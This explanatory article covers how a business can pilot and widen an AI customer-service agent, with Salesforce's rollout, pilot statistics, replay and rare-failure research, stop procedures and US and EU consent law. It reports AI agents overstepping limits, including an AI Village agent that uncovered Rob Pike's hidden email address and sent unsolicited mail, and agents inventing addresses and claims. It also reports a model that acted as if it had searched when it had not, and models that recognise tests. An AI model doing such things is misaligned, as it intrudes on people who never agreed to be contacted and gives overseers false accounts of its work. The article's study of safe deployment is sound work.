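In principle, this gives two-step enablement an advantage over a long series of approvals. An administrator might turn on "Edit live data" once a year, too rarely to develop a habit. Claude Code's users do seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. They reject 39% of the whole plans the tool presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. The comparison isn't clean, because a user may reject a safe plan just because they want something else, but it suggests that people can still say no when a question seems worth considering.

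How well Customer.io's approval cards work probably depends on how many a team sees. A team that sees two a week will probably read them, but one that sees sixty a day may start approving them without much thought, as Claude Code's users do. Anyone in the channel can approve a card. "Auto" mode would remove the cards, but Anthropic's results come from its own automated check on dangerous computer commands, so they don't establish that Customer.io's model can recognise a bad email to customers.

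Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a practice that a business could copy. Kai, a programmer, says he uses auto mode for all his own coding because he doesn't want to click "approve" all day. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he turns the approval prompts back on and reads each comment before the colleague sees it.

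## What a pilot can reveal, and when to widen or stop it

Once a shop has turned on both settings for a small group, it has to decide when to let the agent message more people. A hundred conversations give good evidence about some faults and almost none about others, so the decision depends partly on which faults the shop is most worried about.

### Salesforce's first week

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, put an AI agent built with its Agentforce product on its own help site on 11 October 2024, according to its *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations*. The company had an interest in reporting success, but it has also been open about what went wrong.

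Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes a planned four-week rollout. In the first week, the team offered the agent to 10% of logged-in users and got fewer than 150 conversations. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told the technology news site VentureBeat that he remembered the count as 126 and that his team could read every conversation.

The early conversations exposed several faults in the agent. When customers asked about "live chat" or a product called Digital Engagement, it treated the question as a request to talk to a person. It recommended a competitor's product to one customer and used release notes from 2018 to answer another's question about a recent update. It also sounded like a technical manual, with none of the sympathy a human support engineer would show.

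A low rate of handoffs to humans concealed one fault. Slowey said the team celebrated when the agent passed only 1% of conversations to a human. Then they read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. After the team made it easier to reach someone, the share of conversations passed to a human rose to about 5%.

A few weeks after the launch, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team it was being too conservative, and the team began to expand the rollout faster. By the following July, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week and, by Salesforce's count, resolving about 85% of them. The company doesn't give the share of users who had the agent in weeks two to four, or the number of wrong answers. VentureBeat also reported that support cases fell by only 5%, so many of the conversations the agent resolved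 would apparently never have become cases for staff.

### Faults that a small group will and won't show

Salesforce's early faults were mostly the kind that a careful reader can find in 126 conversations. Other faults could easily have stayed hidden.

| Fault | Will 100 conversations probably show it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tone | Yes | It affects nearly every reply |
| Missing knowledge | Yes, for common questions | Several customers will ask them |
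| Broken handoff | Yes, if staff read the chats | Some customers will ask for a person |
| Duplicate messages | Yes, if the set-up causes them | Each customer gets two |
| Rare false statements | No | Most small samples contain none |
| Tricks by hostile users | No | Invited customers have little reason to try |
| Overloaded staff | No | A small group sends them few chats |
| Problems with unusual languages or accounts | No | Few or none are in the group |

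Messages that start contact can have the same visible faults as replies. When Salesforce first used an agent to email potential buyers, the emails were too generic to be much use to the buyers, according to Salesforce's *5 Lessons We Learned Building the World’s First Agentic Enterprise*. Anyone who read ten of them would probably have noticed the problem.

A pilot can also reveal or miss the same fault depending on its cause. If the boot shop has connected its agent to WhatsApp twice, every pilot customer gets two replies. But if duplicates occur only when the sending service is slow and the program retries, they may first appear on the busiest day in December.

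A handoff rate that staff can manage in a small pilot may overload them at full volume. If the agent passes 5% of chats to staff, a pilot of 100 conversations gives them five extra chats. At the same rate, staff at a retailer with 100,000 conversations a month would have to handle 5,000, many of them on the same few evenings.

### How much a clean pilot proves

Suppose the boot shop lets 20 customers use the agent, each has five conversations, and staff find no failures. If each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

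The shop can now look for the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean pilot. By convention, it rules out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 100 conversations this gives 2.95%. A handy approximation is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

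The clean pilot alone can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures a month for a retailer with 100,000 monthly conversations. The true rate may be far lower, and the shop may have other reasons to think so, such as the vendor's record with similar shops.

The 3% limit is also correct only if five conversations with one customer are as informative as five with different people, and they may not be. If the agent can't read orders that customers placed as guests, all five conversations with a guest customer will fail, and all five with an account holder will succeed. In that case the shop has effectively run 20 trials, and the formula gives a limit of 13.9%. The right limit is usually between 3% and 13.9%, and adding customers lowers it more than adding conversations with the same ones.

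| Independent conversations, all clean | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures at that limit in 100,000 conversations | Chance of having seen a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 990 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 | 95% |

The last column gives the chance that a pilot of *n* conversations includes at least one instance of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. That chance is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 conversations. The boot shop hears from 3,000 people a month, so it would have to give the agent to nearly all of them for a month to have a good chance of seeing such a fault.

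Medical researchers have used the 3/*n* rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, traces its discussion in medical journals to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups. This is useful for languages that few customers use. If three of the boot shop's 100 clean conversations were in Polish, the exact formula puts the upper limit for Polish speakers at 63%, so the shop would know almost nothing about how well the system works in Polish.

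*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula partly because the formula works for other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 raises the limit for 100 clean conversations from 2.95% to 4.5%.

Staff also have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the boot shop's staff spot only half of the wrong answers, the upper limit on the failure rate after a pilot with no reported failures is about 6% instead of 3%. A three-week pilot in June also includes no Christmas deliveries, however many conversations it has.

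### Friendly customers

The formula applies only to people like those in the pilot. Meta's allowlist for WhatsApp holds 20 entries, and a shop filling it will naturally think of colleagues, friends and loyal customers. These people know what the shop sells, write clear questions and forgive mistakes, perhaps without mentioning them.

Suppose nine in ten of the boot shop's customers ask simple questions, which the agent gets wrong 1% of the time. The rest write long complaints about several orders at once, and the agent gets 40% of those wrong. The overall failure rate is then 4.9%. A pilot of 100 simple questions has a 37% chance of showing no failures, in which case the shop would conclude that the failure rate was probably below 3%.

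Drawing 20 names at random from the customer database avoids this, because people who write long complaints are as likely to be selected as everyone else. The sample is no bigger, so the limit is as loose as it would be with 20 friends, but it applies to the shop's customers in general rather than only to its friends.

A sensible compromise is to start with friends to find and fix obvious faults, then draw a random group to decide whether to widen the pilot. The shop shouldn't combine the two sets of results.

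If a shop knows exactly how its pilot group differs from its other customers, it can correct for the difference by weighting the pilot results. Suppose long complaints make up 10% of all conversations but only 5% of those in the pilot. The shop can count each failure in a long complaint twice and each failure in a simple question slightly less than once. This works only if the pilot includes some long complaints.

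### Replaying last month's questions

The shop also has thousands of old conversations. It can give the agent last month's opening messages and have staff check the replies without sending them to anyone. The messages reflect the shop's usual mix of customers, including rude ones and people who write in Polish.

OpenAI tested this idea on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the counts with what happened after the model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

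When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Predicting the rate itself was harder. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

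Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. The boot shop would have the same problem. If it replays a customer's question from 3 March about late boots, the order system will now show that they arrived on the 5th, and the agent will tell her so. The shop would need to restore the order records to how they looked when she wrote.

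Replays also work better for first replies than for whole conversations, because the customer's second message responded to what an employee told her and may make no sense if the agent answered differently.

Real questions have an advantage over invented ones because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Questions that staff make up probably look like tests too.

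The boot shop could therefore replay 3,000 old questions before any pilot customer sees a reply. If staff find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for first replies is 0.1%, much lower than a pilot of 20 people could establish. At 30 seconds per reply, staff would need about 25 hours to read them all.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so asking it once may miss a fault. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular bad behaviour. If that probability is 2%, a pilot customer who asks the question once has a 98% chance of not seeing the behaviour.

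Next, they rank the questions by risk and extrapolate. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. They assume that, for the riskiest questions, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose the boot shop finds that one question in ten has at least a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing a false refund promise, and one in 100 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these odds have exponents of 6 and 4, so the exponent shrinks to two thirds of its value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest question in 1,000 will have an exponent of 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, or about a 1-in-460 chance. For the riskiest in 10,000, the exponent will be 1.78, or about 1 in 60. The shop has tested only 100 questions and seen nothing worse than 1 in 10,000, but it can expect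 a much more dangerous question eventually.

The actual method fits a line through the ten riskiest questions instead of two points. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for events the small sample didn't contain, but an error that large could mean 300 angry customers when the forecast was 30.

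They tested requests for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, which are very different from customer messages about late boots. Their method also assumes that the questions in the small set resemble later ones, so it can't correct for a pilot made up mostly of friends. Because each forecast depends on ten questions, one odd question can shift it a lot.

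Later work has made rare failures easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample mostly from half-written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. Both methods use the model's internal workings, which a shop that rents its agent can't normally access.

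Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If that applies to customer service, a shop that has tested "Where is my order?" a thousand times may still know little about how the system will answer "boots STILL not here".

A shop could still copy the simplest part of this research by asking its 100 most common questions 100 times each. At Meta's estimate of four to five cents per message, that would cost $400 to $500 if Meta charged for the tests. A program could pick out the replies that mention a refund, so staff wouldn't have to read all 10,000. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to use a few initial answers to choose which questions to repeat more often, which could help a shop that can't afford the full set of tests.

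### How far to widen at once

A clean pilot of 100 conversations may justify 1,000 more without justifying 100,000. Let *K* be the number of bad conversations that the shop could put right during the next stage, by apologising, correcting the answer and paying for any loss. After *n* clean conversations, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so a next stage of *N* conversations should produce fewer than 3*N*/*n* failures. Setting this equal to *K* gives

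*N* = *Kn*/3.

If staff can repair 30 bad conversations, a pilot of 100 conversations with no bad ones justifies a next stage of 1,000. If there are no bad ones in that stage either, the next can have 10,000, and the one after that 100,000. Each stage is ten times bigger than the last, but the number of customers at risk stays about the same.

The formula also shows where pilots stop being useful. Suppose the shop worries that the agent might give a customer's address to her violent former partner, and would accept at most a 10% chance of this happening even once. *K* is then about 0.1, and *N* is *n*/30. After 3,000 clean conversations, the shop could justify only 100 more. No realistic pilot can show that such a fault is rare enough, so the shop has to prevent it another way, for example by giving the agent no access to addresses.

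Benioff had a reasonable argument for moving faster, because wide release is often the quickest way to find rare faults. At 126 conversations a week, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 conversations would have appeared about once every eight weeks. At 45,000 a week, it would appear about 45 times a week, and Salesforce could fix it within days.

But when a company learns this way, its customers bear the mistakes. Even if all 126 conversations in the first week had been perfect, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 2.35%, or more than 1,000 bad conversations a week at the later volume. Salesforce had a much stronger case for moving quickly than a pharmacy or a bank would, because its customers were mostly asking how to use business software and could choose a human instead.

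### Why checking every day can mislead

The boot shop should check its results every day, because it may need to stop the agent. But widening the pilot on the first day the results look good would be a mistake.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 3%, and the shop wants to widen the pilot only if the rate is lower than that. If it plans a single test of 100 conversations and requires all 100 to be clean, the agent has a 4.8% chance of passing by luck. Now suppose the shop checks after every conversation and widens the pilot as soon as the latest 100 are clean. The chance of a false pass is about 19% by the 200th conversation, 51% by the 500th and 79% by the 1,000th. If the shop keeps checking, the agent is certain to pass eventually, even though it hasn't improved.

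A *sequential test* allows for repeated checks. One version works like a series of bets. The shop starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each conversation:

- If the conversation is clean, multiply the money by 1.03.
- If the conversation fails, multiply the money by 0.03.
- If the money reaches £20, the agent passes.

If the true failure rate is exactly 3%, the average result of each bet is 0.97 × 1.03 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 1, so the bets are fair. A person who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most 5%, however often the shop checks the results. If the true rate is above 3%, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is lower.

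This protection adds only three conversations for an agent with no failures, which passes after 102 instead of the 99 needed for a single planned test at the same 5% level. One failure raises the total to 221. The shop could make smaller bets, multiplying by 1.015 after a clean conversation and by 0.515 after a failure. An agent with no failures would then need 202 conversations, but each failure would add only about 45 more. The shop must choose the size of its bets before it sees the results.

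*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses bets of this kind to assess the chance that the next conversation will fail in a new way. This question suits pilots particularly well because staff usually fix the faults they find and worry about the ones they haven't seen.

The Good–Turing estimate of that chance, which is rough, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations. If the boot shop has seen three kinds of failure once each in 100 conversations, the chance that the next conversation brings a new kind is about 3%. Kinds seen several times don't count, because the list of common faults is probably complete.

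Li and colleagues turn this into an upper limit that the developer can check after every session. They tested it on records of AI agents writing software, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A boot shop's agent does simpler work and probably fails in fewer ways, but 10% is also a very loose limit.

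Their method counts a spelling mistake and a leaked address equally as new faults. They acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from a fault that is both extremely rare and extremely damaging.

Software companies already use sequential tests when they release ordinary features. Netflix monitors its canary releases continuously while controlling the rate of false alarms, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a framework in which the test results determine whether to expand the release, hold it at its present size or reverse it.

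### Writing the rule before the pilot

People who have spent three months on an agent will find reasons to launch it. If they choose the pass mark after seeing the results, they may choose one the agent has already met. Contact Center Pipeline's *Moving AI Agents From Pilot to Production* therefore advises companies to define success before the pilot. Its author, the consultant Reddy Mallidi, sets four conditions:

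- Customers are at least as satisfied with the agent as with staff who handle the same kind of question.
- Fewer of them have to get in touch again.
- The share of chats passed to staff is under control.
- Customers can reach a person quickly without repeating themselves.

Mallidi bases his conditions on his experience running support teams, not on an experiment. They are sensible, and the one about repeat contacts would help catch the problem behind Salesforce's 1%. But a small pilot can't test all of them. If about a third of customers are normally dissatisfied, the share in a random sample of 100 can easily be nine percentage points higher or lower by chance, so the shop couldn't tell a slightly worse agent from a slightly better one.

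For the boot shop, a written rule might look like this. The numbers are examples.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Minimum sample | 102 clean conversations with randomly chosen customers, or 221 with one failure |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong fact, an unauthorised promise, a duplicate message or an ignored request for a person |
| Who decides to widen | The head of customer service, after reading at least 50 of the conversations |
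| Size of the next stage | At most ten times as many conversations |
| When to narrow | Two failures of the same kind in a day, or a customer who waits over an hour for a person |
| When to stop at once | Any message about one customer's order that reaches someone else |
| Who may stop it | Anyone on the support team |

Widening the pilot requires a large sample, but a single event can be enough to narrow or stop it. This is because narrowing it without good reason makes some customers wait longer for a reply, while continuing when the shop should have stopped gives more customers wrong answers. For the same reason, one named person decides whether to widen the pilot, but nobody should have to find her before stopping the agent.

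The head of customer service is a better choice than the programmer who built the agent to decide when to widen or stop the pilot, because her team will deal with the complaints. She may still face pressure from above. A chief executive can override the written rule, as Benioff in effect did with his team's cautious plan, but he then has to say which condition he is setting aside.

### When the agent changes

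The boot shop's results describe one agent with one model, one set of instructions and one collection of facts. If the shop changes any of these, it has a somewhat different agent.

Salesforce tried to stop its agent from recommending competitors by instructing it not to discuss them. Slowey told VentureBeat that the team listed every major rival by name. The list included Microsoft, so the agent refused to help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce. The fix for a rare fault had created another that affected anyone with an ordinary question about Teams. The team later replaced the list with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest.

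A new model may misbehave at different rates from the one it replaces. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates of 11 of them rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Rates also varied considerably while a single model was in use, perhaps because OpenAI was updating the model's instructions or because people were asking different things.

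Strictly speaking, each change resets the count to zero. If the boot shop has 80 clean conversations, rewrites the agent's instructions and then has 22 more, its upper limit is 12.7%, based on the 22 since the rewrite, rather than 2.9%, based on all 102.

The shop shouldn't have to restart its pilot for every change, such as new opening hours. It could base its checks on how much each change can affect. After adding a fact, staff can ask the agent a few questions about it. After changing the instructions, they can replay several hundred old conversations and compare the new answers with the previous ones. After a model change, they should do the same replay and also return to the small group. If the vendor chooses the model, the shop should ask for notice of any change, because otherwise it may not know that its results are out of date.

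### What stopping cannot undo

After switching off the agent, the shop still has to deal with messages already sent, messages waiting to go out and promises that customers are relying on.

Suppose the boot shop discovers on Tuesday that its agent has been telling people they have 60 days to return boots, when the real period is 30. The shop uses Meta's pause setting to stop the agent from replying. But a customer who got the wrong answer that morning may plan to post her boots back in six weeks. She has no reason to complain yet, and the mistake will harm her only when she tries to return them, long after the shop thinks it has solved the problem.

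The shop can still prevent it by searching its records for every conversation that mentions returns and writing to those customers within the 30 days. It could also accept returns for 60 days from anyone who was promised that. This is an hour's work with 20 customers in the pilot, but a much larger job with 100,000 conversations a month, and the shop may then have to rely on a program to find the right ones.

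Queued messages are easier to forget. The agent may have scheduled follow-ups for the next day, and the shop's own program or the sending service may be holding messages that it couldn't deliver the first time. The off switch may not stop all of these, and any it does stop may still go out when sending resumes. A shop that turns sending back on after a weekend could release two days of old messages at once, telling customers on Monday to expect their boots on the Saturday just past. Staff should therefore empty or review the queue before restarting the agent.

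An order for stopping might be:

1. Turn off sending, and check with a test phone that nothing arrives.
2. Hold every queued message, including those at the sending service.
3. Have staff take over the open conversations.
4. List the customers who received a message with the fault.
5. Correct the message or keep the promise, starting with the customers who will act on it soonest.

The third step requires people. During a pilot with 20 customers, the shop still has all its usual staff, who can take back a few chats. After a year of full release, it may have let some of them go or moved them to other work. Salesforce moved 500 support engineers to other roles, according to VentureBeat. Such a company can still turn its agent off in a second, but its customers may then wait days for an answer, so it has a strong reason to leave a faulty agent running. The boot shop could avoid this by keeping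 enough trained staff to cover a week without the agent, at least until after the agent's first Christmas.

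## Whether the people messaged have agreed to a test

Customers in a pilot receive the agent's messages before anyone knows how reliable those messages are. The boot shop and its vendor have both accepted this, but the 20 customers on the shop's allowlist may not know about the pilot.

### Four things that people call consent

A company that claims to have consent for an AI pilot may mean any of these:

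1. The business agrees to join the pilot.
2. The customer agrees to receive messages from the business.
3. The customer learns that an AI system is writing to her.
4. The customer agrees to take part in a trial.

Strictly speaking, the third is disclosure, since telling someone a fact doesn't ask for her agreement.

The first three can all hold without the fourth. Suppose the boots customer ticked a box at checkout to get order updates on WhatsApp. The shop accepts Meta's AI terms and adds her number to the allowlist, and Meta labels the replies as AI-generated. But nobody tells her that only 20 of the shop's 3,000 monthly customers get these replies, or that the shop is still finding out how often the agent gets delivery dates wrong.

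She knows from the label that the shop has an AI system, and she may reasonably assume that it works. If she knew about the pilot, she might check the date with the carrier before staying home on Thursday.

A customer who leaves the trial probably still wants order updates, so the shop should record her consent to each separately and have staff, rather than the AI system, send the updates.

### AI Village's Christmas emails

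AI Village is a research project run by Sage, a non-profit. Its AI agents have their own computers and email accounts, and they pursue goals that the organisers set. The people the agents emailed were not the project's customers.

On 22 December 2025, AI Digest told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's own page, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails thanking developers and educators for their work. On the first day, Claude Haiku sent 24 and Claude Opus sent 11.

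By Christmas Day the tally was 157 acts, but the page mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business. Almost none of the 157 should have counted under the organisers' rule. An AI model wrote the page's narrative, which carries a notice that it may be inaccurate. It apparently dates one complaint a few minutes before the email that provoked it, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

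One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's published records. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This can reveal an author's email address even when their profile hides it. People who hide their email address probably don't want strangers to write to them.

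The agent sent the email six minutes after recording that it had found the address. It confirmed delivery by checking that its "Sent" folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. The records that Willison published don't show the agent checking whether Pike would want the message.

The email ended with a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system and that the project published conversations online by default, but he had not agreed to hear from the project or to join an experiment. He responded furiously on social media. Dan Abramov, another well-known developer, wrote back that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop."

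On 26 December, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and added an instruction against unsolicited email to the agents' prompt. Later that day they also banned the agents from commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that "we probably should have made this prompt change sooner". The organisers had reported in November that some of the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims, though the agents had invented most of the addresses.

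According to AI Village's blog, the organisers strongly avoid intervening because they want to see how the agents behave on their own. That aim is reasonable for a study of autonomy and helps explain the delay, but a shop has no such reason to hold back when its agent annoys people.

Willison at first thought the organisers should have disabled the email accounts instead of changing the prompt. He then realised that agents with free use of a computer could open a webmail account elsewhere, so some instruction was still necessary. AI Weirdness's *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* argues that an agent able to email real people is no longer in a sandbox. The boot shop's agent is easier to contain if it has no web browser.

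### Willison's objection

AI Village had described the errors in its agents' November emails as a problem. Willison thought this missed the point, because even an accurate email takes time from someone who never agreed to help with the research. He argued that humans should remain the ones who decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

Willison (2026) repeated the objection in May about a café in Stockholm, where the start-up Andon Labs had put an AI agent called Mona in charge. Brooks reports in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* that Mona runs on Google's Gemini and oversees almost everything except making and serving the coffee. Willison found it funny that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. He was less amused that it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and that it often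 sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes. He called such experiments unethical and asked for a human to stay involved in any outgoing action that affects other people.

However, human review and the recipient's consent are different safeguards. If a person at AI Village had approved the email to Pike, it would still have been unsolicited. And a customer who has knowingly joined a trial may be happy to get answers nobody has reviewed.

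Disclosing that the sender is an AI doesn't meet the objection either. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted an email from an agent that introduced itself as an AI. The agent wrote that it had 24 hours to raise its funds from $4.75 to $10 and that it had been given a rule against claiming to be human. Its honesty is welcome, but Schneier still had to deal with another email.

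The objection is weaker for the boot shop because the customer wrote first and wants an answer, so a correct reply saves her time. The objection is stronger if the agent sends her a follow-up after she stops replying, because the agent is then asking for her attention.

### When a small pilot spares people

The best reply to Willison is that any business launching an agent will expose some customers to the agent's faults, and a pilot exposes fewer of them. If the business refuses to run a pilot without everyone's agreement and launches to everybody instead, more people could end up worse off.

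Suppose the agent gives a wrong delivery date in 5% of chats, and staff would take a week to notice after a full release. About 700 customers write in during that week, so about 35 get a wrong date. In a pilot of 20 customers who each write once, about one gets a wrong date.

The benefit is smaller than it looks, because a pilot of 20 chats has a 36% chance of missing the fault. The shop would then release the agent, and 35 more customers would get a wrong date. The expected total is therefore 1 + 0.36 × 35, or about 14 wrong dates. That is still much lower than 35, provided staff read the pilot chats and fix what they find.

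The reply fails if nobody reads the chats, because the shop is then only releasing an untested agent to a few people before everyone else, and the problems the first group has don't help protect anyone.

It also fails when there would have been no wider release. AI Village was not going to send thank-you emails to millions of people, so its experiment didn't prevent a larger number of bad emails. Without the experiment, Pike would not have received an email.

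A shop may also use a pilot to try something it would not release to all its customers. If the manager connects an unfinished refund tool because "it's only 20 people", those 20 are worse off than they would have been in a full launch, since the shop would have finished the tool first.

Even when the reply works, it only compares a pilot with a full release. The shop may have better options, such as replaying old questions or inviting volunteers. If one of those would have revealed the fault, the shop can't justify testing on 20 customers without their agreement by pointing out that a full release would have reached 3,000. And when the possible harm is severe, keeping the group small doesn't make it less severe for the person harmed.

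### American law on AI voices

The main US federal law on AI phone calls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, concerns permission to contact people. It restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) confirms that this includes current AI technologies that generate human voices.

The FCC's decision applies existing restrictions to AI-generated voices but doesn't ban them, as a commentary on the legal site JD Supra points out. A business may use an AI voice if the person called has given prior express consent or an exemption applies. The title of the FCC's announcement, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the decision.

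For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A business can't avoid the rule by having an employee on the line control the artificial voice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) adds that the requirements cover informational calls as well as marketing. If the boot shop operated in America and wanted its agent to phone a customer about a lost parcel, it would need her consent unless an exemption applied.

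Under the Act, a person can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or for their actual loss if that is greater. A court may triple the award if the business broke the rule wilfully or knowingly. One unlawful call to each of 20 pilot customers could cost the shop $10,000, and one to each of 3,000 customers could cost $1.5 million, or $4.5 million if tripled. A business therefore has a financial reason to start small, though checking its consent records first would be better.

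Courts may not always follow the FCC. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts hearing these lawsuits must interpret the Act themselves, while giving appropriate respect to the agency's view. A judge could in principle decide that some AI voices are not "artificial", although that would be a strange reading of the word.

The rule also has limits that matter for customer service. As the FCC (2024) quotes it in a later proposal, the Act prohibits "initiating" a call without consent. On that wording, it doesn't apply when a customer calls the shop and an AI voice answers. The ruling is about voices, so it doesn't cover a written WhatsApp reply, although other rules under the Act apply to text messages. If a customer has agreed to receive AI calls, the ruling doesn't require the shop to tell her that the agent is being tested.

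### Disclosure and testing under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person in that situation. For the boot shop, the provider is normally the vendor.

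The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July. For systems that were on the market before 2 August, it gives companies four more months to comply with a different part of Article 50, which requires them to mark AI-generated content. It doesn't postpone the duty to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system.

Articles 60 and 61 of the Act cover agreement to trials of high-risk systems. This legal category includes systems that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness, as well as some AI in products such as medical devices. Article 60 lets a provider test such a system in real conditions before putting it on the market. Recital 141, in the Act's explanatory introduction, lists participants' informed consent among the necessary guarantees.

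*Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, as published by Springlex, requires people to agree freely, before they take part, and after receiving clear information about the test. They must also be told how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. The provider must date and document their consent and give them a copy.

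The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in many products that EU safety law regulates. It previously covered only uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the wider testing rules. The main duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products.

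Most customer service agents are not high-risk, so Article 60 doesn't cover them:

| What the agent does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Tells customers when their boots will arrive | No |
| Explains the returns policy or books a fitting | No |
| Emails people who might buy something | No |
| Explains how to set the clock on a gas boiler | No |
| Assesses a customer's credit before letting her pay in instalments | Probably |
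| Screens job applicants by chat | Probably |

The boiler example reflects another 2026 change. Under the amended Article 6, AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance doesn't count as a safety component of a product. But the exception doesn't apply if a failure of the system would endanger health or safety, so an agent that controls the boiler's gas supply could well be high-risk.

Article 60 also concerns tests before a system goes on the market. A retailer that buys a finished credit-checking agent and tries it on 20 customers is using a product already on sale, so it would presumably have to meet the ordinary high-risk rules once they apply.

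The AI Act therefore requires disclosure in the boot shop's pilot, but it doesn't require customers to agree to a trial. EU privacy law still applies to the shop's customer data and marketing messages.

### Asking the customers

Shops let trainees answer the telephone without asking callers to agree to a test. An AI agent that answers simple questions, such as when the shop opens, probably doesn't need customers' consent either, as long as it is clearly labelled as an AI and customers can quickly reach a person. If a wrong answer could cost the customer hundreds of pounds, or the shop couldn't put it right afterwards, the shop should ask for the customer's consent first.

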